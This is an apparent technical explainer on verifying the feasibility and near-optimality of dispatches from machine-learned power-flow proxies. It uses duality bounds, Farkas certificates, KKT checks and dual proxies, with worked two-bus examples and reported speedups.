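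The penalty is usually easy to notice on a small grid. If the unit of overload is the usual 100 MW, a penalty of 150,000 per unit comes to $1,500 per megawatt-hour. A 10 MW overload then adds $15,000 an hour to a generation cost of $4,200, so the dispatch costs more than four times the optimum. But on a large grid with an hourly cost of $1 million, the same overload adds only 1.5%. An operator who accepted every dispatch within 2% of the minimum cost could accept this one without noticing that a line was over its limit.

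US operators' own software treats thermal limits as soft, so a proxy with hard limits would solve a different problem from the market's. Softening constraints also helps with training. Bhan and colleagues soften every constraint, including the power balance, while they fine-tune GridSFM, because this joins the separate pieces of the AC feasible set into one. They expect some violation to remain in the model's output, so they apply a projection to it.

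The operator can fix this by checking the overloads separately from the cost. The proxy by Klamkin and colleagues already calculates the overload on each line as the last step of its repair, so the operator only has to test whether any of them is above zero. An overload doesn't necessarily mean that the proposal is bad, because sometimes no dispatch can avoid it. A feasibility check can't tell whether another dispatch would have avoided the overload.

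### Tolerances and averages

A claim that a model produces feasible dispatches means little without the tolerance used to check it, because tolerances differ enormously. Giraud and colleagues accept a 1% imbalance, which came to 132 MW on their largest grid, whereas Bhan and colleagues allow 1 kW at any bus. On a grid of that size, a dispatch with a single mismatch of 89 MW would pass the 1% test but exceed the 1 kW limit by a factor of 89,000.

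Averages can hide violations even more easily. On the 2,000-bus grid, GENCO's average active-power residual was 0.059 MW per bus. Every bus could be off by 0.059 MW, which would be harmless. The same average could also come from a 117 MW mismatch at one bus in every case and none elsewhere, and an operator would want to reject all of those dispatches.

Large errors of this kind do occur. Puech and colleagues also tested GENCO and three other models on power flow problems. GENCO's average residual was below 1% of the average power at a bus on most of the 118-bus tests, but the worst residuals of all four models were very large, often several times the average power at a bus. These worst residuals do not show how many test cases had errors this large. For the 118-bus AC OPF model of Khandelwal and colleagues, the largest power-balance residual before clipping was 0.21 per unit, more than four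 times the average. A wider neural network they used for comparison had an average of 0.22 per unit and a maximum of 1.80, which is 180 MW on the customary 100 MVA base.

Averages are reasonable for comparing two models and help an operator estimate how often the fallback solver will have to run. But each line heats up according to its own flow, so an average can hide an overload. A better report gives the largest violation in megawatts, the line or bus where it occurs, and the share of cases with any violation above a stated tolerance. Kemabonta and colleagues come close to this, but they report the median of the largest mismatch in each scenario, so about half of the scenarios had a larger one.

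An operator approving a single dispatch doesn't need these statistics, because the check already gives the violation on every line and the operator can take the largest. The operator can also offset the tolerance by lowering each limit by that amount before the test. If the tolerance on a 100 MW line is 0.1 MW, checking against a limit of 99.9 MW ensures that any dispatch that passes keeps the calculated flow within 100 MW.

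### A check of the model, not of the grid

All these checks compare a dispatch with equations and data that describe the grid. If the description is wrong, a dispatch can pass and still overload a line. Suppose hot weather has reduced the capacity of the two-bus line to 90 MW, but the operator's data still lists 100 MW. The proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW passes, but the line carries 8 MW too much. Tightening the check's tolerance wouldn't catch the overload.

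Errors like this can arise in several ways. Puech and colleagues explain that line properties drift during the day because temperature affects a line's resistance and makes it sag, which changes its capacitance. The model's topology can also be out of date. If two 50 MW lines connect A and B and one has just tripped, an operator whose model still contains both will calculate 49 MW on each, while the remaining line carries 98 MW. Demand forecasts can also be wrong.

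A feasibility check covers stability only as far as someone has added stability limits to the dispatch problem. The power-flow equations describe a steady state, in which voltages and flows have settled. They don't show whether the generators would stay synchronized in the seconds after a short circuit, or whether the voltage controls would return the system to a steady state. Operators study these questions with separate simulations and can then add the results to the dispatch problem as extra limits, such as a limit on the total flow over a group of lines.

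A conventional solver has the same weakness because it optimizes over the same data, and checks in other fields can also miss a wrong specification. A learned model has the added problem that its training examples may come from an outdated version of the grid. The operator can catch the resulting bad proposals by checking them against current data, but the check will miss any errors it shares with the proposal.

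The best response is therefore to repeat the check on an AC model that someone else built, with data from a different source where possible. Even changing the software can reveal discrepancies. Kemabonta and colleagues put three conventional solvers through the same evaluation as GridSFM. Two agreed almost exactly on cost and never overloaded a line. The third, PIPS, reported success on 494 of the 500 South Carolina scenarios, but its solutions exceeded line ratings in 98.8% of the cases compared. The paper doesn't explain why. The programs may represent the lines or their limits differently, in which case the operator would have to find out which representation is closer to the real equipment.

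Independent software doesn't help detect a wrong line rating if both programs read it from the same file. To find such input errors, the operator needs measurements. Comparing calculated flows with metered ones can expose a wrong topology or a bad parameter, but only for conditions the grid has already experienced.

### When no feasible dispatch exists

When a proposal fails a check, the operator knows only that this dispatch won't work. The prediction may have been poor, in which case the fallback solver will find a better dispatch. Or there may be no feasible dispatch, in which case the operator has to take other measures, such as starting another plant or cutting off some customers. Testing more proposals can't prove that no feasible dispatch exists, because there are infinitely many possible dispatches and each failed test rules out only one.

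For linear problems, a theorem called Farkas' lemma provides a way to settle it. If the constraints have the form Ax ≥ b, with an equation counting as two inequalities, exactly one of these statements is true:

```
(a)  some x satisfies  A x ≥ b
(b)  some y ≥ 0 satisfies  Aᵀy = 0  and  bᵀy > 0
```

The vector y contains a weight for each constraint. If statement (b) holds, multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results cancels all the variables. This leaves the inequality 0 ≥ bᵀy, which is false because bᵀy is positive. No x can satisfy all the constraints, because it would also have to satisfy their weighted sum. The lemma also guarantees the converse, which is harder to prove, that such weights exist whenever a linear problem is infeasible.

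Suppose equipment trouble limits plant B to 40 MW, while demand is still 150 MW and the line has a hard limit of 100 MW. Three constraints with a weight of 1 each, and zero for all the others, are enough to prove that the problem is infeasible:

| Constraint | Written with ≥ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output must cover demand | p_A + p_B ≥ 150 | 1 |
| Line limit | −p_A ≥ −100 | 1 |
| Limit of plant B | −p_B ≥ −40 | 1 |
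| Weighted sum | 0 ≥ 10 | |

These weights are the certificate of infeasibility that a linear solver can return. Finding them takes about as much computation as solving a dispatch problem, but checking them takes one matrix multiplication and a few comparisons, much like checking a dispatch. They also show the operator which constraints conflict and that the grid is 10 MW short.

The same weights can be used to find how much overload is unavoidable. With a soft limit, the line constraint becomes −p_A + s ≥ −100, where s is the overload, and the weighted sum becomes s ≥ 10, so every dispatch overloads the line by at least 10 MW. The dispatch of 110 MW and 40 MW, which was poor when plant B could produce 200 MW, is now the best available.

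AC problems have no equally convenient test, and deciding whether one has a feasible point is computationally hard in general. A failed power flow doesn't prove infeasibility, because the solver may have failed due to a poor starting guess. On the two-bus line, Newton's method fails immediately if it starts at θ = 90°, where the slope of 1,000 × sin θ is zero, even though an angle of 5.6° gives the required 98 MW. Even if one choice of set-points has no power-flow solution, another choice might have one.

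A full AC OPF solver also searches over the set-points, but only locally, so its failure to converge doesn't prove infeasibility either. In tests by Kemabonta and colleagues on 500 South Carolina scenarios, two solvers failed to converge on the same 12. A third solver, PIPS, failed on only 6 of the 500, so it must have converged on at least 6 of those 12. Since PIPS often exceeded line ratings, the results don't show whether those scenarios are feasible. Kemabonta and colleagues therefore treat non-convergence only as a proxy for infeasibility.

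GridSFM's classifier depends on the same proxy. Yang and colleagues labeled a training scenario infeasible if the solver didn't converge or if they had deliberately created a conflict between its constraints. At best, the classifier predicts whether a solver would succeed. This helps a planner who wants to sort thousands of scenarios and send only the borderline ones to a solver. But the classifier gives only a confidence score with its prediction, with no weights that anyone could check, and it can fail on a new grid. On a 6,470-bus grid outside its training data, it labeled all 750 scenarios infeasible, although 355 were feasible. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from that grid corrected nearly all of these errors.

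An operator who needs proof that an AC problem is infeasible can look for it in a convex relaxation. The relaxation's feasible set contains every feasible AC dispatch, so a proof that the relaxation is infeasible shows that the AC problem is too. If the relaxation has a solution, the AC problem may or may not have one. Engineers can then add an artificial power source at every bus and search for the smallest total injection that makes the equations balance. The buses with active sources show where the grid seems to be short of power, so the operator can look for a remedy there. But this search is usually local too, so a smaller injection, or none at all, might have been enough.

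## What does it take to prove that a dispatch is close to the cheapest?

A dispatch is optimal if no other feasible dispatch costs less, so proving optimality requires accounting for every alternative, while checking feasibility only involves the dispatch itself. The two-bus proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW costs $4,560 an hour. An operator who tried 99 MW and 51 MW would find that it costs only $4,530, which proves that the proposal isn't optimal. But a thousand trials that found nothing cheaper wouldn't prove that a proposal is optimal, because an untested dispatch could still cost less.

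The operator therefore needs one argument that covers all the alternatives. For a linear program, this is a weighted sum of the constraints, like the certificate of infeasibility, except that the weights are chosen so that the terms in the variables add up to the cost instead of cancelling.

### A lower bound from weighted constraints

Write the program as "minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b", with an equation again counting as two inequalities. Give each constraint a weight that is zero or positive, and choose the weights y so that the weighted left sides add up to the cost, which means Aᵀy = c. Then every feasible x satisfies:

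```
cᵀx = (Aᵀy)ᵀx     because Aᵀy = c
    = yᵀ(Ax)      the same products, grouped differently
    ≥ yᵀb         because Ax ≥ b and no weight is negative
```

This result is called weak duality. The weights are the dual variables, and bᵀy is a dual bound, meaning that no feasible dispatch can cost less than bᵀy. The three-line derivation assumes only that x is feasible, so it holds for every feasible dispatch.

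On the two-bus grid, two constraints are enough:

| Constraint | Written with ≥ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output must cover demand | p_A + p_B ≥ 150 | 50 |
| Line limit | −p_A ≥ −100 | 30 |
| Weighted sum | 20 p_A + 50 p_B ≥ 4,500 | |

The left side of the last row is the hourly cost, so no feasible dispatch costs less than $4,500. The proposal costs $4,560 and is therefore at most $60 above the minimum. The operator can conclude this without knowing the cheapest dispatch.

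The duality gap is the cost of a feasible dispatch minus a dual bound. It is never smaller than the optimality gap, which is the dispatch's cost minus the true minimum. Klamkin and colleagues express the duality gap as a percentage of the dual bound, which gives 60/4,500, or 1.33%. Dividing by the dispatch's cost instead would give 1.32%, slightly less than the true gap, so the percentage would no longer be a guaranteed upper limit on that gap.

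### Any pair of prices gives a bound

It looks hard to find weights that reproduce the cost exactly, but the limits on the plants make it easy. Pick any price a for bus A and any price b for bus B, and let f be the flow from A to B. Then:

```
20 p_A + 50 p_B
  = 20 p_A + 50 p_B + a (f − p_A) + b (150 − f − p_B)
  = 150 b − (b − a) f − (a − 20) p_A − (b − 50) p_B
  ≥ 150 b − 100 |b − a| − 200 max(0, a − 20) − 200 max(0, b − 50)
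```

The two terms added in the second line are zero for every feasible dispatch, because plant A's output equals the flow and plant B supplies the rest of the 150 MW. The third line collects terms. The last line replaces each term with its lowest possible value, given that the flow is at most 100 MW in either direction and each plant produces between 0 and 200 MW. Plant A's profit per megawatt-hour at price a is a − 20, and plant B's at price b is b − 50.

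Different prices give bounds of very different quality for the same proposal:

| Price at A | Price at B | Dual bound | Duality gap of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $4,500 | $60 (1.3%) |
| $20 | $48 | $4,400 | $160 (3.6%) |
| $20 | $60 | $3,000 | $1,560 (52%) |
| $20 | $20 | $3,000 | $1,560 (52%) |

All four bounds are valid. With $20 at both buses, the bound equals the cost of serving everyone from plant A, as if the line had no limit. Each dollar that B's price falls below $50 lowers the bound by $50, but each dollar above $50 lowers it by $150, because plant B's imagined profit on 200 MW then grows by $200.

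The same method works on large grids. In *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) prove that when every variable has finite lower and upper limits, a formula can calculate the weights of those limits from a guess at the weights of the other constraints. The formula compares each variable's cost with the value that the guessed weights assign to that variable. If the value is higher, the difference becomes the weight of the upper limit, and if it is lower, the difference becomes the weight of the lower limit. They also prove that no other way of completing the same guess gives a stronger bound.

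When line limits are soft, the dual problem that Klamkin and colleagues write out has an extra condition that the weight on a line can't exceed the penalty for overloading it. Suppose the penalty on the two-bus line were only $10 per megawatt-hour. Plant A could serve all 150 MW for $3,500, including a $500 penalty, so a claimed lower bound of $4,500 would be false. Under the extra condition, the prices at A and B could differ by at most $10. The condition rarely matters with the penalties researchers normally use, but a check has to include it.

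### Why a perfect certificate exists

Strong duality, unlike weak duality, guarantees that good weights exist for a linear program, as long as some dispatch is feasible and the cost can't fall without limit. Most of this result follows from Farkas' lemma.

Let C be the true minimum cost and choose any target t below it. No feasible dispatch costs t or less, so adding the requirement "cost at most t" to the constraints makes the problem infeasible. By the lemma, there are weights that prove this: y for the original constraints and w for the new one, none of them negative, with

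```
Aᵀy = w c     and     bᵀy > w t
```

The weight w can't be zero, because y would then prove that the original problem was infeasible. Dividing everything by w gives weights that reproduce the cost exactly and yield a bound above t. Since t can be arbitrarily close to the minimum cost C, so can the dual bounds. A linear program with a finite optimum also attains its best bound, so some set of weights gives exactly C.

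With a target of $4,400 on the two-bus grid, the weights are 50 for demand, 30 for the line and 1 for the cost requirement. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives 0 ≥ 100, which is false, so no dispatch can serve this demand for $4,400.

Every optimal dispatch of a linear program has a short proof of optimality, which a solver finds while solving the problem. A short proof is not guaranteed to exist for problems with yes-or-no variables.

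### Checking a given pair

Suppose that someone hands the operator both a dispatch and a set of weights. Subtracting the dual bound from the cost gives a useful identity:

```
cᵀx − bᵀy = yᵀ(Ax − b) = Σ (weight of constraint i) × (slack of constraint i)
```

The slack is the margin by which the dispatch satisfies a constraint. With prices of $20 and $50, the proposal's whole gap comes from the line, whose weight of $30 times its 2 MW of unused capacity gives $60. With prices of $20 and $48, the line contributes 28 × 2 = $56, and the other $104 comes from plant B, which runs at 52 MW although the price is $2 below its cost. The total is $160, as before. The identity shows where the gap arises, but not how much of it is due to the dispatch and how much to the prices. Here, $60 is due to the dispatch and $100 to the prices.

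No term in the sum can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every constraint has either zero weight or zero slack. Together with the earlier requirements, this gives the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

1. The dispatch satisfies every constraint (primal feasibility).
2. No inequality has a negative weight (dual feasibility).
3. The weighted constraints add up to the cost, Aᵀy = c (stationarity).
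4. Each constraint has zero weight or zero slack (complementary slackness).

DC OPF is a linear program, so a dispatch is optimal exactly when some set of weights meets all four conditions, as *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) points out. For AC OPF the conditions are only necessary, according to *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (2025), so a dispatch that is only locally optimal can also meet them.

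The check takes about as much work as testing line flows. On the 9,241-bus Pegase grid, the operator multiplies the line weights by the transposed generator part of the PTDF matrix to get the price at each generator, which takes 23 million multiplications, the same as for the flows. Comparing these prices with the 1,445 generators' costs gives the unit profits, and the rest is a few sums over lines and generators. In practice the check can take far less work, because lines with zero weight drop out of the multiplication and few lines are full at any time. Ferrando, Pagnier and colleagues (2023), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Electricity Markets*, cite the New York operator's finding that only about 15 of its 2,203 lines regularly run at their thermal limits. If 20 lines on the Pegase grid had a nonzero weight, computing the prices would take about 29,000 multiplications.

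Optimality is harder to check than feasibility because the operator needs the weights as well as the dispatch, and a proxy that returns only a dispatch doesn't supply them.

### What wrong prices can do

The derivation of the bound does not depend on where the prices come from. A trained model could supply them, as could yesterday's market run or even a plant owner with an interest in the outcome.

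Suppose a plant owner wants the operator to accept 60 MW at A and 90 MW at B. This dispatch is feasible but costs $5,700, or 26.7% more than the minimum. The owner can try any pair of prices, but none gives a lower bound on the minimum cost above $4,500, so the duality gap is always at least 26.7%. Poorly chosen prices can only widen the gap, which makes the dispatch look further from the cheapest than it is.

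Inaccurate prices can easily cause a good dispatch to be rejected. If the operator accepts duality gaps of up to 2%, prices of $20 at A and $48 at B cause it to reject the original proposal, even though the proposal's cost is within 1.3% of the minimum. With the price at A set to $20, the proof succeeds only if the price at B is between about $49.41 and $50.20. The operator doesn't have to trust the source of the prices, but the source does need to be accurate most of the time, or the fallback solver will run so often that the proxy saves nothing.

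The guarantee holds only if the operator computes the bound from its own costs, demands and limits, and the dispatch passes the feasibility check. The first condition is needed because a supplier who could change those numbers could produce any bound. The second is needed even though the bound is sometimes enough to show that a dispatch is infeasible. For example, the overloaded dispatch of 120 MW and 30 MW costs $3,900, and no feasible dispatch costs less than $4,500, so it must be infeasible. But this works only when the bound is higher than the dispatch's cost. Prices of $20 and $38 give a valid bound of $3,900, so an operator who had skipped the feasibility check would calculate a gap of zero and conclude that the overloaded dispatch was optimal.

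### Predicting which constraints bind

Another way to get a certificate is to predict which constraints bind, meaning the optimal dispatch meets them with no slack. Misra, Roald and Ng (2018), in *Learning for Constrained Optimization*, introduced this prediction as an intermediate step for learned models. They collect the sets of binding constraints that occur in solved examples, solve a smaller problem for each set using only its constraints, and check whether each solution is feasible for the full problem. As in the lazy-constraint method, each smaller problem is a relaxation, so any solution that passes the check is optimal for the full problem.

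*Learning for DC-OPF* (Deka and Misra, 2019) replaces the small optimization problem with linear equations. A linear program with n generators normally has an optimal dispatch at which n − 1 limits bind in addition to the power balance, which gives n equations for the n unknown outputs. A neural network predicts which limits bind, and a single matrix operation then gives the dispatch.

This is faster, but a feasibility check is no longer sufficient. On the two-bus grid, one limit has to bind besides the power balance. The equations for three possible guesses give the following:

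| Limit guessed to bind | Dispatch (A, B) | Weight on that limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 100 MW | 100 MW, 50 MW | 30 | Optimal |
| Plant B at zero | 150 MW, 0 MW | 30 | Overloads the line by 50 MW |
| Plant A at zero | 0 MW, 150 MW | −30 | Feasible, but costs $7,500 |

The third guess leads to a dispatch that passes every feasibility check but costs $3,000 too much. The only sign of this is the negative weight. To get the weights, the operator solves a second set of equations, using the transpose of the same matrix, which require the weighted binding constraints alone to add up to the cost. Complementary slackness holds automatically, because only constraints without slack receive a weight. If the dispatch is feasible and no inequality has a negative weight, all four KKT conditions hold and the dispatch is provably optimal.

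Deka and Misra instead handle wrong guesses by using the network to pick several candidate sets and keeping the cheapest feasible dispatch. This finds the optimum whenever the right set is among the candidates, but the operator can't tell from the result whether it was. If the sign test were added, the operator could check this with little extra computation.

The network's first guess was right in 94% to 99% of test cases on grids of 24, 162 and 300 buses, but in only about 63% on a 73-bus grid. One of its top three guesses was right in at least 98.7% of cases on all four grids. The paper attributes the poor first guesses on the 73-bus grid partly to generators with identical costs, which give several dispatches the same total cost. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may therefore have been optimal, and a KKT check would have accepted those.

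The method relies on few binding sets occurring in practice, although the number of possible sets grows exponentially with grid size. Misra and colleagues counted the sets that occurred on 15 test grids when they varied each load independently, with a standard deviation of 3% in one of their two settings. A 1,888-bus French grid needed only 3 sets. A 240-bus grid, which engineers had condensed from a larger network, had shown 2,993 after 22,000 samples, and about 8% of new samples still revealed another. The low counts may not hold over a full day of operation. Klamkin and colleagues show in *PGLearn* that varying loads independently produces a very narrow range of total demand, because the variations largely cancel out. A wider range would presumably produce more binding sets.

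Zhang, Chen and Zhang (2020) use prices to find the binding set. In *A Convex Neural Network Solver for DCOPF with Generalization Guarantees*, they train a network to predict the minimum cost as a function of demand. The slope of that function at each bus is the price there. A plant whose cost is below the price must run at its maximum, and one whose cost is above it must run at zero, so equations are needed only to find the outputs of the remaining plants. In their tests, over 93% of the resulting dispatches were optimal, whereas more than half of those from networks that predicted outputs directly were infeasible.

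Beylunioğlu, Duimering and Pirnia (2025), in *A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-form Solutions to Quadratic Programs*, use the KKT conditions to build the model itself. They start from one known set of binding constraints, whose equations give an exact formula for the solution, and gradually change the demand until the formula violates a KKT condition. They use the violated condition to decide which constraint to add or drop, then add the new set's formula to the network. The finished model is exact, up to rounding, wherever the procedure has found the right set. However, their largest problem had 63 primal variables, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with problem size, so it is doubtful that the search could cover them all on a national grid.

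This method is closer to all or nothing than a dual bound from predicted prices. A correct set proves that the gap is zero, but a set with one wrong member can produce an overloaded line or a negative weight, which leaves the operator with a rejected dispatch. Slightly wrong prices still give a valid but looser bound on the gap, such as 3.6% instead of 1.3%.

### Measured gaps are not proofs

Many papers on learned dispatch report an "optimality gap" of around 1%, which sounds like the same kind of guarantee. It usually isn't. The researchers solve a set of test cases with a conventional solver and calculate, for each one:

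```
measured gap = (cost of prediction − cost of solver's answer) / cost of solver's answer
```

For a linear problem, this is the true gap of that test case, and it can be smaller than a proved gap. But the operator can't calculate it for a new dispatch without running the solver, and can only assume that the new case resembles the test cases. That assumption can fail badly. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which proxies with average gaps under 1% had worst cases above 100%.

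Sampling can give the assumption statistical support. The procedure of Misra and colleagues draws samples until it establishes, with 99% confidence, that the binding sets not yet found have a combined probability below 5%. This guarantee applies to the share of future cases, drawn from the same distribution, that the collected sets will solve. An operator still can't tell from it whether a particular dispatch is one of the cases those sets miss.

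A measured gap is also of little use if the prediction is infeasible, as Klamkin and colleagues warn in *PGLearn*. The overloaded two-bus dispatch, for example, has a measured gap of −13%. In tests by Song and colleagues on a 3,970-bus grid, an existing model called DC3 had a smaller gap than their own model (0.17% versus 0.99%) but kept fewer generators within their reactive-power limits (91% versus 97%).

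The gap can't be measured when the reference solver fails. Song and colleagues tested their model on 23 snapshots from one day of Korean grid operation and reported gaps of 0.11% to 0.84% for 18 of them. In the other five, the conventional solver didn't converge, so there was no reference cost to compare with the model's. An operator would most want to use the model's answer in those five cases.

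Finally, the reference solution for AC OPF may be only a local optimum, as Song and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Local optima are usually close to the true minimum, but if one were 4% above it, a prediction with a measured gap of 1% would cost about 5% too much. Only a lower bound on the minimum cost can reveal this, because a comparison with the same solver would still show a 1% gap.

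## Can a learned model supply the proof along with the dispatch?

Any choice of prices gives a valid dual bound, so an operator can use prices predicted by a neural network even though the predictions are never exact. A model that predicts these prices is called a dual proxy. A dual proxy and a dispatch proxy together give the operator a proposed dispatch and a proven limit on how far its cost is above the minimum.

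### From predicted prices to a valid bound

Tanneau and Van Hentenryck introduced the general method, Dual Lagrangian Learning, in 2024. Earlier researchers had mostly predicted dual variables to give a solver a better starting point, which doesn't have to satisfy the dual constraints. (The main exception was a proxy for a convex relaxation of AC OPF.) A bound is valid only if the dual constraints hold exactly, and a network's raw output almost never satisfies them. Dual Lagrangian Learning therefore predicts only some of the dual variables and calculates the rest so that the constraints hold.

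For economic dispatch, Klamkin and colleagues use a network that reads the demands and predicts a price λ at the reference bus and a number π_l for each line. Everything else follows from these formulas, where r_g is the price at generator g's bus:

```
price at bus b               r_b = λ + Σ_l PTDF_lb π_l
weights of line l's limits   max(0, −π_l) forward,  max(0, π_l) backward
weight of Pmax_g             u_g = max(0, r_g − c_g)
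weight of Pmin_g             v_g = max(0, c_g − r_g)
bound                        Σ r_b d_b − Σ F_l |π_l| + Σ Pmin_g v_g − Σ Pmax_g u_g
```

Suppose the network predicts λ = 48 and π = −28 for the two-bus grid. With B as the reference bus, the PTDF entries are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the prices are $20 at A and $48 at B. The line's forward limit gets a weight of 28. Plant A's cost equals the price at A, so its limits get no weight. Plant B's cost is $2 above the price at B, so its minimum output of zero gets a weight of 2. The bound is 48 × 150 − 28 × 100 = $4,400.

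The completion works for any prediction because the dual constraint for a generator fixes only the difference between its two weights, v_g − u_g = c_g − r_g. Raising both weights by $1 preserves this difference but lowers the bound by Pmax_g − Pmin_g. The best pair therefore has the smallest possible weights, with at least one of them zero, and the two formulas give this pair.

This argument doesn't cover line overloads, because they have no upper limit. For these, Klamkin and colleagues design the network's last step to keep every π_l between −M and M, so that no line's weight exceeds the overload penalty M.

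Tanneau and Van Hentenryck train the network to make the average bound as high as possible. A valid bound never exceeds the minimum cost, so a higher one is always better, and training needs no solved examples. In tests on linear relaxations of knapsack problems, their bounds had average gaps of 0.07% to 1.93% from the optimum, compared with 20% to 275% on the same dual problems for DC3, a general method for adding constraints to neural networks. DC3 has to predict more variables, and its correction step doesn't guarantee the quality of the bound.

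Van Hentenryck reports results for an early dual proxy on DC OPF with hard line limits. The gaps here are between the bound and the true minimum cost, on 5,000 test cases per grid:

| Grid | Average gap | 99th percentile | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegase, 1,354 buses | 0.23% | 2.15% | 13.8% |
| Pegase, 2,869 buses | 0.25% | 3.73% | 10.3% |
| French, 6,470 buses | 0.50% | 1.96% | 7.0% |

The gaps are excellent on average, but a few are large. Because of these, an operator with a 2% tolerance would reject at least 1% of dispatches on either Pegase grid, even if every dispatch were optimal.

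The $4,400 bound has the same problem on the two-bus grid. With it, the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW has a gap of $160, or 3.6%, and even the optimal dispatch, which costs $4,500, would have a gap of 2.3% and fail a 2% test. Researchers have to train the dual proxy as carefully as the primal one for good dispatches to be accepted.

### Accept or solve

Klamkin and colleagues combine a primal proxy, a dual proxy and a conventional solver. For each case, their hybrid solver does the following:

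1. Predict a dispatch and repair it with the proportional response layer.
2. Predict λ and π, and complete the remaining weights.
3. Calculate the duality gap as a percentage of the bound.
4. If the gap is within the operator's tolerance, return the dispatch and the prices. Otherwise, run the fallback solver and return its answer.

Either way, the cost exceeds the minimum by at most the tolerance. The guarantee applies to each case separately and doesn't depend on the model's past record. The operator can change the tolerance without retraining the model. Another approach is to bound a trained network's worst-case optimality gap before deployment, as *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) does for DC OPF.

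Klamkin and colleagues train both networks at once, with the duality gap as the loss. The gap is the dispatch's cost minus the bound. Each network affects only one of these two numbers, so the networks learn exactly as they would if trained separately. The gap is useful because it measures how close the pair is to optimal without any solved examples. Klamkin and colleagues use it to decide when to lower the learning rate and which version of the networks to keep.

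Training doesn't require solved cases, so every pass can use new demands. With 20,480 cases per pass and 5,000 passes, the networks train on about 102 million different cases. For the 9,241-bus grid, training took 70 minutes on one GPU. Solving that many cases with the paper's own conventional solver on 24 processor cores would take about three and a half days.

They also tried a loss that counts only the part of the gap above a target tolerance ε:

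```
hinge loss = max(gap − ε, 0)
```

With a tolerance of 1%, the operator would accept a dispatch with a gap of 0.9%, so reducing that gap to 0.3% saves no solver time. Reducing a gap from 1.1% to 0.9% saves an entire solver run. The plain loss falls more for the first reduction because it is larger, whereas the hinge loss falls only for the second.

### How much faster it is

Klamkin and colleagues tested the hybrid solver on 240,000 new cases per grid, as many as in a study of 10,000 scenarios for each hour of a day. The conventional solver took 90.8 seconds on the 1,354-bus grid, 199.7 seconds on the 2,869-bus grid and 711.2 seconds on the 9,241-bus grid. The proxies took 0.03, 0.09 and 0.64 seconds. The speedups below include the time that the fallback solver spends on rejected cases:

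| Grid | Training loss | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | Plain | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | Hinge at 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | Plain | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | Hinge at 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | Plain | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | Hinge at 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The hinge loss is better than the plain loss at its target of 1% and above, but worse at 0.5%. The difference is very large on the smallest grid, where the hinge loss triples the speedup at 1% but nearly eliminates it at 0.5%, because it doesn't penalize gaps that are already below 1%. The plain loss is the better choice for an operator who might tighten the tolerance later.

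These speedups depend partly on the hardware. The proxies ran on an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-center GPU, while the conventional solver, HiGHS, ran on ordinary processor cores. Other parts of the comparison favor HiGHS. Klamkin and colleagues solved the cases individually, then assumed that 24 cores would share the work perfectly. They also left out the time for building the optimization models but included the time for moving data to and from the GPU. HiGHS is open source, and a commercial solver or one that runs on a GPU might narrow the gap.

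The dispatch problem is also simpler than a real market's, with linear costs and no reserves or ramp limits. Linear costs limit the experiment more than the method, since Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also give a completion formula for quadratic costs. The line limits are soft, so a certified dispatch still needs the separate check for overloads.

Each pair of networks also works for only one grid, and demand is the only input that varies. In a real market, plants change their offers and lines go out of service. The operator could still use the old networks after such a change, and the certificate would remain valid as long as the cost and the bound came from current data. But the predictions would be less accurate, so the gaps would grow and the fallback solver would run more often until someone retrained the networks.

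### The cost of a rejection

The average time per case depends heavily on the share of rejected proposals:

```
average time = prediction time + rejection rate × solver time
```

Even if predictions took no time at all, the speedup couldn't exceed 1 divided by the rejection rate. A 1,000-fold speedup therefore requires a rejection rate below 0.1%. On the 9,241-bus grid, the requirement is stricter because prediction alone takes 0.09% of the solver's time:

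| Rejected proposals | Speedup on the 9,241-bus grid |
|---|---|
| None | 1,111 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 526 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 10% | 10 |

Klamkin and colleagues don't report rejection rates, but the formula gives rough values if rejected cases take as long to solve as average ones. On the largest grid, the speedups of 64 to 82 at a tolerance of 0.5% imply that 1.1% to 1.5% of proposals failed. At a tolerance of 1%, the failure rate was at most about 0.05%, or 120 of the 240,000 cases. At 2%, the networks trained with the hinge loss had almost no failures, and their speedup is essentially the maximum possible. On the smallest grid, the speedup of 1.9 implies that over half of the proposals failed.

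These rejection rates are low, given that a proof has to cover the full gap. The speedup is very sensitive to the tolerance because the rejection rate changes with it. On the largest grid, tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.5% raises the rejection rate from a few in ten thousand to more than one in a hundred, and the solver then takes most of the computing time.

### A single run with a deadline

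An average over 240,000 cases is the right measure for a risk study, but a real-time market has to produce one dispatch every five minutes. If the operator rejects the proposal, the solver has to finish in the time that remains, so the relevant measure is the solver's longest plausible time.

For plain economic dispatch, the operator has ample time to run a solver if the proxy's answer is rejected. Van Hentenryck reports that Gurobi needs 1.0 second on average for the 9,241-bus grid and 4.7 seconds for a 30,000-bus grid, in a version of the problem with reserves. A rejection delays the solver by a few milliseconds, which leaves it almost the full five minutes. But the proxy is also of little use here, because it saves about one second out of 300.

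The proxy is much more useful when the operator has many cases to solve. In Van Hentenryck's example, one scenario for the next 24 hours consists of 288 five-minute dispatches. A solver solves all 288 in about 15 minutes, and a proxy takes about 5 seconds. A risk study needs thousands of such scenarios.

A proxy could also help with a single case if the problem is too hard for the solver to finish in time. Van Hentenryck gives solver times for a security-constrained version that includes each generator's automatic response to an outage, which requires yes-or-no variables. On a 1,354-bus grid, the average was 97 seconds, but the slowest case took 1,126 seconds, almost 19 minutes. Falling back on the solver would therefore usually meet a five-minute deadline but sometimes miss it. On a 6,515-bus French grid, even the fastest case took 77 minutes.

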